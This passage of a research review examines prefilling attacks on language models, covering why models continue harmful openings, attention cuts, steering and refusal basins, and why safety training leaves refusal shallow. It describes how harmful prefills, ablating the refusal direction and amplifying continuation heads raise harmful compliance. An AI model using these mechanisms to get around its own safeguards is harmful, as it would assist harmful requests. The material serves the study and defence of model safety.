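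Part of the effect might come from ending the sentence, since Kim and colleagues found that refusals tend to start at that point. But Zhang and colleagues found a sign that the header itself reactivates refusal. In one Gemma example, several internal features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and rose sharply on the header, especially on the word that names the speaker.

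### Asking the model whether it meant it

A follow-up question also starts a new turn, and researchers can use it to ask the model about its earlier answer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) gave 1,085 harmful requests to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every request once normally and once after a harmful prefill. The user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" A classifier labelled each reply by whether the model called its answer intentional or disowned it.

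The main results cover only requests for which the prefill changed whether the answer was safe. On these, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the prefilled answers as intended. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because the models also disowned many answers that nobody had tampered with. They claimed only about 48% of their normal answers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the difference between the two rates, which they call the recognition gap:

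| Model | Claimed normal answer | Claimed prefilled answer | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 84.0% | 50.4% | 33.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |

These are six of the ten models. The smallest Gemma model was more likely to claim the harmful answers than its normal ones, and the largest Llama model barely distinguished between the two.

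A model could disown a prefilled answer because it detects that someone else started it or because the content is harmful. To tell these apart, Nguyen and colleagues tried harmless prefills of the same length, on subjects unrelated to the request. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models claimed these answers as often as their normal ones, so harm seems to be why they disowned the harmful ones. Two Gemma models disowned the harmless prefills at least as often as the harmful ones. They may have detected the insertion, but they may also have disowned these answers because starting on the wrong subject looks like an accident.

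The models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. The three largest Qwen models had often said that they didn't mean the prefilled answer, but when the user asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, they almost always denied it, with or without a prefill.

Nguyen and colleagues then removed the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described, this time by editing the weights of six models. The recognition gap fell to within six percentage points of zero in all six. An edited model may comply even without a prefill, which would make its answers with and without one more alike and automatically shrink the gap. But in four of the models, the gap closed mainly because the model identified more of the prefilled answers as its own, so the direction seems to affect whether a model identifies them that way.

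Removing random directions also reduced the gap in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the gap doesn't depend only on refusal. In Qwen3-14B, removing random directions reduced it about as much as removing the refusal direction did. The difference between the two was clearest in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Across all the requests, removing the refusal direction cut that model's gap to 2.4 points, while removing a random direction left it at 17.6 on average.

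So when a model disowns an answer, it may often be refusing late more than reporting where the text came from. For example, when asked whether it had intended its answer, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes replied only that it could not provide information on harmful activities. About half of the Llama models' disavowals cited ethical rules or policy, and about half of the Gemma models' disavowals attributed the answer to a failure of their safety measures.

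Models rarely volunteer such judgments. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether 14 models noticed when earlier assistant messages in ordinary conversations had been replaced. When asked, several could identify the replacements well above chance. When the user just told them to continue, they almost never mentioned anything odd, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

Training a model to be better at recognising prefilled answers afterwards doesn't make it more likely to stop while it is complying. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to claim their normal answers and disown prefilled ones. The recognition gap widened in all six models with at least 8 billion parameters, but most of the nine became more likely to continue a harmful prefill. In the worst case, the share of successful attacks rose by 28.6 percentage points.

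## Why a harmful opening keeps its hold

A model that has begun to comply can still represent the request as harmful, yet it usually goes on complying. A common explanation is that two tendencies influence each token and can conflict. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what is already there, and safety training later teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early version of this idea under the name "competing objectives", meaning conflicts between a model's capabilities and its safety goals. Before an answer starts, the two tendencies need not conflict, because a refusal is a natural continuation of a harmful request. After a harmful prefill, they do conflict, because continuing the text means complying.

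Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call the first tendency autoregressive consistency. By their definition, a base model has it on a set of answers if, for each answer and any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which every next token satisfies

P_base(y_{t+1} | x, y_1 ... y_t) > 1 − ε

In words, once enough of the answer exists, the model is almost certain of each following token. Ordinary prose is never that predictable, so Lyu and colleagues looked for a weaker version of this pattern. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two Llama base models assigned to each actual next token. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions and levelled off at roughly 0.5, which is high for an exact token because there are usually several ways to phrase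 the same thing. It rose for both refusals and harmful answers, so a base model tends to continue whichever it has started.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the two tendencies inside chat models with 7 billion parameters by switching off individual attention heads during an attack on the prompt. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made harmful answers more common, and a continuation head if switching it off made them less common. They then multiplied the output of three heads of one kind by five. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 16% of AdvBench requests without this change, 4% with safety heads amplified and 64% with continuation heads amplified.

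These heads clearly have opposite effects on compliance. But linking the continuation heads to pretraining is an interpretation, because Deng and colleagues named the heads based on how they affected harmful answers and didn't test whether the continuation heads also help a model continue harmless text.

Kwon tested the competition more directly by intervening on the prefill's influence and then repeating the key experiment on a base model. Most of the experiments used the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and the short, agreeable prefill that had cut its refusal rate from 100% to 3%.

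### Strengthening the harm signal

If the model complies because the harm signal has too little influence on the answer, strengthening the signal should bring refusals back. Kwon took the direction that a harm probe had learned and added it to the hidden states at layer 12. The experiment covered 22 tokens, made up of four prefill tokens and the 18 that the model generated next. These are the results for 100 harmful requests:

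| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Strength per token | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 3% |
| All 22 tokens | 1 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 42% |
| Second half | 2 | 6% |
| All 22 tokens | 0.5 | 0% |
| Every other token | 1 | 1% |
| Every other token | 2 | 48% |

Strengthening the signal over only the first half of the answer worked as well as strengthening it throughout. Strengthening it over only the second half had little effect, and the total amount can't explain why, because it was the same as for the whole answer at strength 1. The strength at each token also had to pass some threshold, since half the strength over all 22 tokens did nothing.

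The first half includes the prefill, and changing the prefill was essential. When Kwon changed the hidden states of only the generated tokens, at most 3% of answers became refusals, compared with 57% in the same run when the change included the prefill. Later tokens attend to the prefill, so changing its hidden states changes the information they receive.

The 6% for the second half is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had only about 11 tokens left to write when that intervention began. Kim and colleagues found that refusals tend to begin after a sentence ends, and many of these answers may have stopped before finishing a sentence. Longer continuations might have shown more late refusals.

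Some of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any way. In another run at the same layer, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random vectors of the same length restored 14% on average, with a range of 0% to 60% across 24 vectors. Kwon also tried a more drastic intervention, replacing the whole hidden state at the start of the answer. The model refused every time, whether the replacement was the average state for harmful requests or the average state for harmless ones.

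The first test alone would have looked like strong evidence that the harm signal controls refusal. Together, the two tests suggest that this model can refuse after a prefill once something interrupts the continuation, even if the intervention adds no information about harm, since the harmful request is still in the text.

Recovery also depended on how firmly the opening committed the model. With a very short prefill, applying the harm direction restored refusal in 86% of cases. At the same strength, it restored refusal in 6% to 12% of cases when the prefill was longer and committed the model to more.

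### Adding back the refusing state

A single direction captures only part of what differs between a refusing model and a complying one. Kwon therefore ran 260 harmful requests with and without the prefill and averaged the hidden states over the early generated tokens in each condition. The difference between the averages was

d = s_refusing − s_complying

Kwon then added d to the hidden states while the model answered 100 other harmful requests after the prefill. Adding it over the first half of the answer raised refusals from about 0% to 74%, and adding it throughout raised them to 78%. Adding it only at the first token gave 13%. A random vector of the same length gave 0%, so disturbing the hidden states can't by itself explain this result. In Phi-3-mini, a model from a different family, d gave 69% and a random vector gave 2%.

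When Kwon added the vector to answers that began with the same prefill but responded to harmless requests, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. So the vector doesn't make the model refuse everything, and the content of the request must still influence the answer.

However, d comes from answers in which the model was already writing a refusal, so it includes whatever the hidden states encode about the refusal's words. Adding it could restart a refusal without revealing what had prevented one. Kwon raises this objection to a similar experiment on the MLP steps, where adding back the difference restored 47% of refusals. A later, more precise experiment found no sign that those steps pulled the model toward refusal. The state transfer shows that the model can still reach refusal partway through a harmful answer, but it doesn't show what stops the model from doing so unaided.

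In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) found something similar in newer models and after much longer prefills. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a hidden state makes more likely, to track one signal for refusal and another for harmfulness. Both weakened as the prefill grew. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal was still above that level.

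Yang and colleagues then used software to raise the refusal signal whenever it fell below a target. For comparison, they applied the same procedure along random directions. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to the StrongREJECT requests after a 500-token prefill.

| Model | No intervention | Random directions | Refusal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 90.4% | 80.5% | 0.3% |
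| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 91.7% | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 90.7% | 53.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

In Gemma 4, random directions worked almost as well as refusal directions, much as harmless hidden states had worked as well as harmful ones in Kwon's replacement experiment. In the other three models, the choice of direction clearly mattered. The method usually pushed the refusal signal well past its original level, although Yang and colleagues describe it as restoring refusal. They set the target at two or three times the stronger of the two signals at the assistant header.

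The two studies differ on where an intervention has to act. In Qwen3.5-4B, correcting only the generated tokens reduced harmful answers to 4.8%, while correcting only the prefill tokens left them at 18.2%. Kwon's harm direction had almost no effect when applied only to generated tokens. The studies used different directions, strengths and answer lengths, so the prefill tokens may not be as important for other interventions as they were in Kwon's position test.

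### Cutting attention to the prefill

Adding something to the hidden states shows what can overcome the prefill. To find out what the prefill itself contributes, Kwon removed part of its influence. Each attention step gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. Kwon added

ln(1 − λ)

to the scores that linked the early generated tokens to the prefill. With λ = 1, the weight on the prefill falls to zero and the other tokens share what it had. The words of the prefill stay in the text, but the early generated tokens can no longer read them directly.

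A good control has to remove the same amount of attention from other tokens. The prefill received only about 8% of the total, while a few special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of the text, receive far more. So for each request, Kwon chose other prompt tokens whose combined attention was close to the prefill's.

| Attention removed | Refused | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
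| From early tokens to the prefill | 24% | 18% |
| The same amount, to other prompt tokens | 1% | 50% |
| From late tokens to the prefill | 4% | 53% |
| From all generated tokens to the prefill | 29% | 3% |

The early cut raised refusals by 21 percentage points more than the control did, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 30 points. In Phi-3-mini, the refusal rate was 25% with the cut and 1% with the control. So the model keeps using the prefill over the next few tokens, and this helps sustain compliance. Cutting the late connections made no difference, probably because by then the answer contained other compliant text to continue from.

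This experiment can't explain how compliance starts, because the network computes the first generated token from the hidden state of the last prefill token, before the cut takes effect.

The return to refusal was limited. After the early cut, at least 58% of the answers contained neither a recognised refusal nor content that Kwon's automated rule flagged as harmful. The rule misses some harmful prose, so not all of these answers were safe. If refusal strongly attracted this model, weakening the prefill's influence should have produced a refusal rate above 24%.

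### The same cut in a base model

These results fit two explanations. Safety training may have given the model a mechanism that turns recognition of harm into refusal, and the prefill may suppress that mechanism. Cutting attention to the prefill would then let it work again. Alternatively, the model may comply because it is continuing the opening, as any language model would. Cutting attention to the prefill would then make the model less likely to continue the opening, and it could refuse or do something else instead.

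Testing the cut on a base model can distinguish between these explanations, because a base model has had no safety training. If the cut works by releasing a safety mechanism, the base model should produce about as much harmful content with the cut as without it. If the cut works by weakening ordinary continuation, harmful content should fall in the base model too.

In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the early cut reduced flagged content from 64% to 25% of answers, while the matched control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the cut reduced it from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% under the control. The 39-point drop in the smaller base model was at least as large as the 33-point drop in its chat version. The hold of a harmful opening therefore comes mostly from ordinary text continuation and doesn't depend on anything that safety training adds.

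A possible objection is that base models can also refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models 90%. A comment on the post points out that the base models of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were not trained on unfiltered web text, so they may have picked up refusals from their training data. If Kwon's base model also had a tendency to refuse, the cut could have released that tendency instead.

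Kwon's next measurement makes this unlikely. When the base model became less likely to continue complying, hardly any of the lost probability went to refusal.

### The pull that safety training adds

For each early token, Kwon measured the probability of the compliant continuation and the total probability of tokens that typically begin a refusal. The measure of interest was

concentration = rise in refusal probability / fall in compliance probability

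A concentration of 1 would mean that all the probability lost by compliance went to refusal, and 0 would mean that none of it did. The chat model's concentration was 0.24, and the base model's was 0.03. This difference is the most direct evidence that safety training adds a pull toward refusal in the middle of a harmful answer. The pull is small, since even in the chat model about three quarters of the probability lost by compliance went elsewhere.

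The chat model's concentration was about eight times the base model's, but its gain in refusal probability was less than three times as large. In the chat model, compliance lost 5.6 percentage points, and refusal gained about 1.3 of them. In the base model, compliance lost 17 points, and a concentration of 0.03 implies that refusal gained about 0.5. The chat model's concentration was so much higher partly because its compliance probability fell less.

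A gain of 1.3 percentage points per token could still matter over a long answer. If each token had an extra 1.3% chance of starting a refusal, that would produce a refusal within nine tokens about 11% of the time and within 100 tokens about 73% of the time. But Kwon observed the gain only while cutting attention to the prefill, which doesn't happen in an ordinary answer, so the calculation doesn't predict how often a model recovers without help.

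The comparison also varied the prompt format along with safety training. The chat model received its usual chat format, while the base model received plain text to complete. The chat format itself may make a refusal more likely, because it presents the text as an assistant's reply. Giving both models the same format would show how much of the difference comes from training.

The measurement also doesn't show whether the pull toward refusal is active or passive. Some part of the network could be constantly pushing toward refusal while the prefill suppresses that push, or refusal could be a fallback that the model produces because it is the likeliest text once the opening has less influence. Kwon looked for an active source in the early MLP steps by changing only the information about the prefill that entered them. Compliance became less likely in both models, but the concentration on refusal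 was only 0.007 in the chat model and 0.001 in the base model. The pull must come from elsewhere, and these experiments don't locate it.

The early cut didn't bring refusals back in the 7-billion-parameter chat model, which further limits the conclusion. Refusals made up 24% of answers before the cut and 20% after it. The cut did reduce flagged content from 16% to zero, compared with 23% under the matched control. The prefill therefore influenced answers through attention at both sizes, but the cut restored refusals only in the smaller models. Kwon worked alone, and the measurement of 0.24 comes from 60 requests to one small model. The evidence is much stronger for ordinary continuation than for the learned pull, because ordinary continuation appeared in base models of two sizes and had a larger effect.

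### Why safety training doesn't loosen the hold

Developers train models on whole refusals, so it may seem odd that the training changes so little beyond the opening. Lyu and colleagues explain this through the size of the training signal at each token. When supervised fine-tuning makes a token y_t more probable, the push on that token's score before normalisation is

1 − P(y_t | x, y_1 ... y_{t-1})

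Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02. The push is then 0.98. Ten tokens into the refusal, the base model may already give the next word a probability of 0.98, so the push is only 0.02. Training therefore changes how the answer begins and leaves the rest to the base model's existing behavior. Direct preference optimization also trains on harmful answers to make them less probable, but their later tokens are predictable too, so the same argument applies.

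Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, and if C is a bound on how strongly the network's weights affect its scores, then the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than

C √(2ε)

With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.14C, so training can hardly change the later predictions. With ε = 0.5, which matches the probabilities Lyu and colleagues measured, the bound is C and no longer shows that the later tokens matter less. They acknowledge that their measurements support only a soft version of the assumption.

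The informal argument holds up better than the theorem. Much of the uncertainty in the middle of a refusal concerns wording, such as whether the model offers "help" or "support". Those tokens can still produce a sizeable training signal, but it affects how the model phrases a refusal and has very little effect on whether it refuses, because that is already settled by then.

The theorem has another gap. It assumes that training steps are small enough to keep the later predictions close to the base model's and that training succeeds at the first few tokens, but it doesn't prove that such small steps are enough to teach the model to refuse. It therefore gives a good reason to expect shallow alignment from ordinary training data without showing that it is unavoidable.

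The same tendency to continue the existing text should keep a refusal going once it has begun, but only as long as the text stays consistent. Lyu and colleagues found that outside interference can displace even a well-established refusal, so refusal is not an absorbing state when someone can disturb the answer.

### Wrong turns in factual answers

If a harmful opening keeps its hold mostly because models ordinarily continue what they have started, other kinds of error should persist too. Akarlar's experiments on made-up facts offer a comparison without harmful requests. Copying a hidden state from a false answer into a correct one usually made the correct answer false, but copying in the other direction seldom corrected a false answer.

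Spoiling peaked at 87.5% and repair at 33.3%, each at the best of 28 layers. The averages over all the layers were 68.5% and 16.0%. Even at its worst layer, spoiling had a higher rate (54.2%) than repair had at its best.

The averages are more trustworthy than the peak of 87.5%, because the best result among many layers, each tested with few trials, will look better than it is. When Akarlar tested the same layer and token again in a later experiment, the false state spoiled only 58.3% of correct answers. The asymmetry remains after allowing for this overestimate.

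As in Kwon's position test, Akarlar found that a model was easiest to correct soon after it went wrong. At layer 20, a correct state repaired 29.2% of false answers when inserted at the first step after the runs could diverge, but only 12.5% when inserted two steps later. A false state did about the same damage at every step. In both studies, a brief correction usually failed.

The asymmetry may not carry over to refusal. Akarlar's model already tended to give false answers on these prompts, whereas a chat model with no prefill nearly always refuses harmful requests. A strong prefill reverses that tendency. Akarlar also notes that safety-trained models may behave differently.

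A fair comparison would use harmful requests and openings for which refusal and compliance are about equally likely. Researchers could then copy hidden states in both directions between refusing and complying answers to the same request, with matching controls for each direction. Kwon's weaker opening came close to this balance, but Kwon copied states only with the stronger opening, and only from complying answers to refusing ones.

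## Basins for refusal and compliance inside the network

Recovery can happen across tokens, but a hidden state also changes from layer to layer while the network processes a single token, and this movement could have its own attractors. If someone disturbs a hidden state halfway through the network, the remaining layers may cancel the disturbance before it affects the next word. That might explain why Kwon's harm direction restored many refusals at full strength and none at half strength.

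### How layers can form a basin

Suppose that a single number s describes where a hidden state lies between compliance (−1) and refusal (+1), and that every layer applies the same made-up rule:

s ← 1.5s − 0.5s³

A state at −1, 0 or 1 stays where it is, and 0 is the boundary between the two basins. Eight layers move s from 0.1 to 0.998, or from −0.1 to −0.998. A push of 0.9 moves a complying state from −1 to −0.1, so it ends up complying again, while a push of 1.1 moves it to 0.1, so it ends up refusing.

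Under the rule, the distance between two states very close to 0 grows by a factor of 1.5 at each layer, or about 26 over eight layers, while two states near 1 end up almost identical. So someone who didn't know the rule could still find the basins by measuring how far the layers spread neighbouring states apart.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, do this for real networks. A hidden state has thousands of entries, so they can only examine slices of the space. They take a hidden state x and a perpendicular direction u of length one, and draw a circle:

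γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and x̂ is x scaled to length one. The circle passes through x at θ = 0, the direction of u at 90° and −x at 180°. Every point on it has the same length as x. Straight lines worked less well because states far along a line become very long and dominate the result.

They then run the points on the circle through a block f of one or more layers, which gives a new curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)), and measure its speed:

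‖dη/dθ‖

The layers pack neighbouring points closer together where the speed is low than elsewhere on the circle, and spread them out where it is high. A stretch of low speed between two peaks counts as a basin because states that start anywhere in it come out much the same. To draw maps, the researchers use a sphere instead of a circle and measure how much the layers stretch each small patch of its surface.

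Low expansion is weaker evidence of an attractor than a return to a fixed point would be. It shows that a block of layers is insensitive to small changes, but the layers all differ, and a hidden state passes through each of them only once per token.

### Basins for all kinds of text

Finlayson and colleagues first studied hidden states from ordinary documents in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they drew a circle through two of these states, each was usually in its own basin, with a peak in speed between them. They also made artificial states with the same averages and correlations as the natural ones, and pairs of these generally shared a basin. The peak was higher for a natural pair than for an artificial one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

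They also found signs that hidden states move toward natural regions. Natural states grow moderately in length from layer to layer, whereas many artificial ones shrink at first. After more layers, the artificial states grow at nearly the natural rate. This is closer to attraction than low expansion is, although length gives only limited information about a state's position.

Earlier work had found similar regions. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) gradually blended the hidden states of two texts that differed only in their last token. For some pairs, GPT-2 Large's output barely changed at first, then jumped to the output for the other text. The jump became sharper with each layer. The effect disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant, but changed little when they held the attention outputs constant. In *Characterizing stable regions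 in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that stable regions become more defined with further training and in larger models.

The natural states in the circle experiments came from random tokens in random documents. Networks therefore seem to have basins for all sorts of content, and finding one for refusal wouldn't show that refusal is special.

### Moving one token into the refusal basin

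For the refusal experiment, Finlayson and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct and a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues had found. They mapped the hidden states along this direction at each token of three answers.

When the model explained why the sky is blue, its hidden states lay in a basin on the compliance side, and many maps showed a second, shallower basin on the refusal side. When it refused to explain how to poison someone, the pattern reversed. The researchers then asked about the sky again and moved the hidden state at the first answer token into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the hidden states of later tokens also tended to fall in the refusal basin, even though the researchers had moved only the first.

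This shows that refusal can persist after a brief push, but not why. Once the model has written the first words of a refusal, ordinary text continuation would keep it refusing and keep its hidden states in the region typical of refusals. The states altered by the push also remain available to later tokens through attention.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) face the same ambiguity in a larger study, *One Token Can Be Enough*. They steered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, starting at the last token of the prompt, and tested them on harmful requests from HarmBench. Steering one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the models' general abilities. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiments whether a lasting internal state or the generated text carries the effect forward.

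Another of their results suggests that the first few words don't fully explain the effect. Briefly steering a model at the start could also change how it formatted its final answer to a mathematics problem, even after all the reasoning in between. To distinguish between the explanations for refusal, researchers could steer the first token, replace the words that follow with compliant ones, and check whether the model still returns to refusing.

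A harmful prefill is a harder case than a question about the sky, because the answer already contains compliant text. When Kwon added the refusing state at only the first generated token after such a prefill, it restored few refusals. Kwon used a much smaller model and a different method, but the result suggests that an intervention that works at the start of an answer may fail once the model is complying.

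The Llama example is also only an illustration. It covers one harmless and one harmful request, with no harmful prefill and no success rate over a larger set. A proper test would need many requests and equally large pushes in random directions, since such pushes restored some refusals in Kwon's experiments.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well, so a map along only one refusal direction may also miss other routes between the basins.

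Steering may also be easier in one direction than the other. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, suggest that there is more room to steer Llama 2 chat models away from refusal than toward it. They call for more experiments. Part of the difference could arise because a model that already refuses most requests can't refuse many more.

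### The test with languages

The quantitative evidence that basins affect a model's output comes from a different task, steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Finlayson and colleagues chose this task because a single token usually shows which language the model is writing. Hidden states from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three separate basins, and the English basin was the largest.

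If steering works by moving a state into another basin, a push that is too weak or too strong should miss that basin. The researchers therefore adjusted the strength for each token so that the state landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows what the model produced next for 10,000 tokens of English web text. The remaining outputs, such as punctuation, belonged to neither group.

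| How the strength was set | Chinese | Not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, without tuning | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on 1,000 other tokens | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Aimed at the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible strength for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming at the basin needed no tuning and worked better than the best fixed strength, but only by about three percentage points, so most of the benefit came from choosing a reasonable overall strength. The experiment tested only one next token at a time, so it supports the idea that basins influence what the model writes next, but doesn't show whether the model would stay in Chinese or return to English over a longer text.

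### What the layers correct

Layers might not resist all disturbances equally. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pushed hidden states at an early layer along pairs of directions and mixtures of the two. They recorded how large a push had to be before it substantially changed a late layer. Let a and b be the amounts of push along the two directions, each scaled so that 1 is just enough on its own. The mixtures that were just large enough roughly satisfied

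a^p + b^p = 1

If p is 2, only the total size of the scaled push matters. If p is greater than 2, a push that combines directions has to be larger than a push along one direction to have the same effect.

The median p was 2.3 for directions with a clear meaning, such as a language, a sentiment or a grammatical tense, and 2.0 for random directions. The effect is small, since at a p of 2.3 an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than a pure push, but meaningful directions also gave values above 2 in five other models.

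Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction. A network probably represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and the network would benefit from filtering out the interference while keeping the real features. They note that the general resistance to small pushes could instead come from broad basins of attraction.

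They didn't test refusal, but a refusal direction is a difference between two averages, like their meaningful directions, so it may behave similarly. If so, a push along it would pass through the layers more easily than a mixture of such pushes. This would help an attacker steering the model toward compliance as much as a defender steering it toward refusal.

Some correction happens even when nobody disturbs the network. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers partly reverse what the previous layer added, in five of the seven model families they studied. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. In three OLMo models whose training they could follow, this behavior emerged during pretraining, so it doesn't depend on learning to refuse.

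A network can also appear to repair itself without having a basin. When researchers disable one component, others often seem to compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four models that judged whether statements were true. They varied the strength of a component's signal from normal through zero to fully reversed, rather than only removing it. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal. Most of these were already counteracting the signal at normal strength, and did so less as it weakened.

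Opposition from later layers to a push away from refusal doesn't by itself show that refusal has a basin, because those layers might shrink every push by the same proportion. If they cancel 30% of each push, a push of 10 leaves 7 and a push of 1 leaves 0.7. Neither returns to zero, and no threshold separates pushes that fail from pushes that succeed. To test for a threshold, researchers would need to try many strengths and look for a sudden change in the result.

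### Returning to the topic under steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for recovery in what models write while being steered. They asked 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered the answers toward unrelated topics at every token. They took the steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many features, some with a recognisable meaning.

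In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it toward the topic of body positions. The model began by describing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation. They call this kind of recovery Endogenous Steering Resistance.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% of its answers the last attempt was better than the first. Each of four smaller models improved this way in less than 1% of its answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The count misses answers that return to the question without an explicit restart. The models differ in training as well as size, so size may not explain the gap.

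The researchers then disabled 26 features they had selected by comparing answers paired with the right question to answers paired with the wrong one. Restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, while disabling random features didn't reduce them. The selected features therefore contribute to restarting, but they aren't a simple detector for off-topic text, because about half were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text.

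A control experiment with prefills shows that reading off-topic text can be enough to make a model restart its answer, so restarting doesn't require resistance inside the layers. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the same model continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In comparable runs with steering, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

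It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers kept steering the model and scored the relevance of what it wrote next. The average score was 8.7 with no prefix, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having relevant text in the context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from internal resistance, but the model's own correction might also be a stronger cue than an ordinary passage.

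These results don't carry over easily to refusal. An answer about body positions doesn't fit a question about probability, so both the question and ordinary text prediction favour a return to the topic. But a harmful answer fits a harmful request, so the tendency to stay on topic could help keep a model complying. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering toward harmful content.

### Why correction can also protect compliance

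A harmful prefill changes the text, and the network computes the hidden states that normally go with that text. If compliance has its own basin, these states may already be well inside it. The layers would then not correct them, and would tend to cancel a small push toward refusal.

Kwon's failed half-strength intervention fits this account but doesn't prove it, because a threshold can also appear at the output. With greedy decoding, for example, raising a refusal token's probability doesn't change the text until that token becomes the most probable one.

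The layers could help recovery when the starting value of s is near the boundary. Suppose that, in the made-up rule for s, the text so far sets this value at each new token. In the middle of a harmful sentence it might be −0.1, which the layers turn into firm compliance. If it rises to 0.1 at the end of the sentence, the same layers produce a firm refusal. The layers make the outcome more decisive, but the text has to move the starting value across the boundary.

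Sharper basins could make recovery more or less common, depending on which side of the boundary the partial answers are on. They would also make a refusal harder to reverse once it begins. Correction across layers therefore better explains why a model keeps refusing or complying than why it would switch.

To test directly whether the basins inside the network are connected to recovery across tokens, researchers could map hidden states after harmful prefills of increasing length. The maps would show whether a refusal basin still exists nearby and how far away its boundary is. If that distance predicted which answers later turned to refusal, the result would support the connection.

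## How training makes recovery more or less likely

Developers rarely train a model on answers that start to comply and then refuse, so most models get almost no training in recovery. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, attacked two Llama 3 chat models with 800 prompts each and recorded where the refusals began. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 478 times within the first five tokens of its answer, and the 70-billion-parameter model did so 441 times. Each model refused only twice after that point.

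### Why the practice is missing

Ordinary safety training can look completely successful without teaching recovery at all. If a harmful answer h consists of the tokens h_1 to h_n, its probability is

P(h | x) = P(h_1 | x) × P(h_2 ... h_n | x, h_1)

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training reduces P(h_1 | x) to 0 and leaves the other factor at 1. The model never starts the harmful answer by itself, but always finishes it if someone supplies the first token. Tests without a prefill would not detect this weakness.

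The learning signal also gathers in the early tokens. Lyu and colleagues explained this by predictability: once a refusal has begun, the base model can already guess most of what follows, so there is little left to learn. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that a token's position matters too. They define the signal at position t as the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the token's log-probability responds to small changes in the network's weights θ:

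‖∂ log P(y_t | x, y_1 ... y_{t-1}) / ∂θ‖

They expect this to shrink as the answer goes on, for two reasons. Later tokens depend on a longer context, so the signal passes through more attention computations and is diluted. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights that process them receive a signal from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term.

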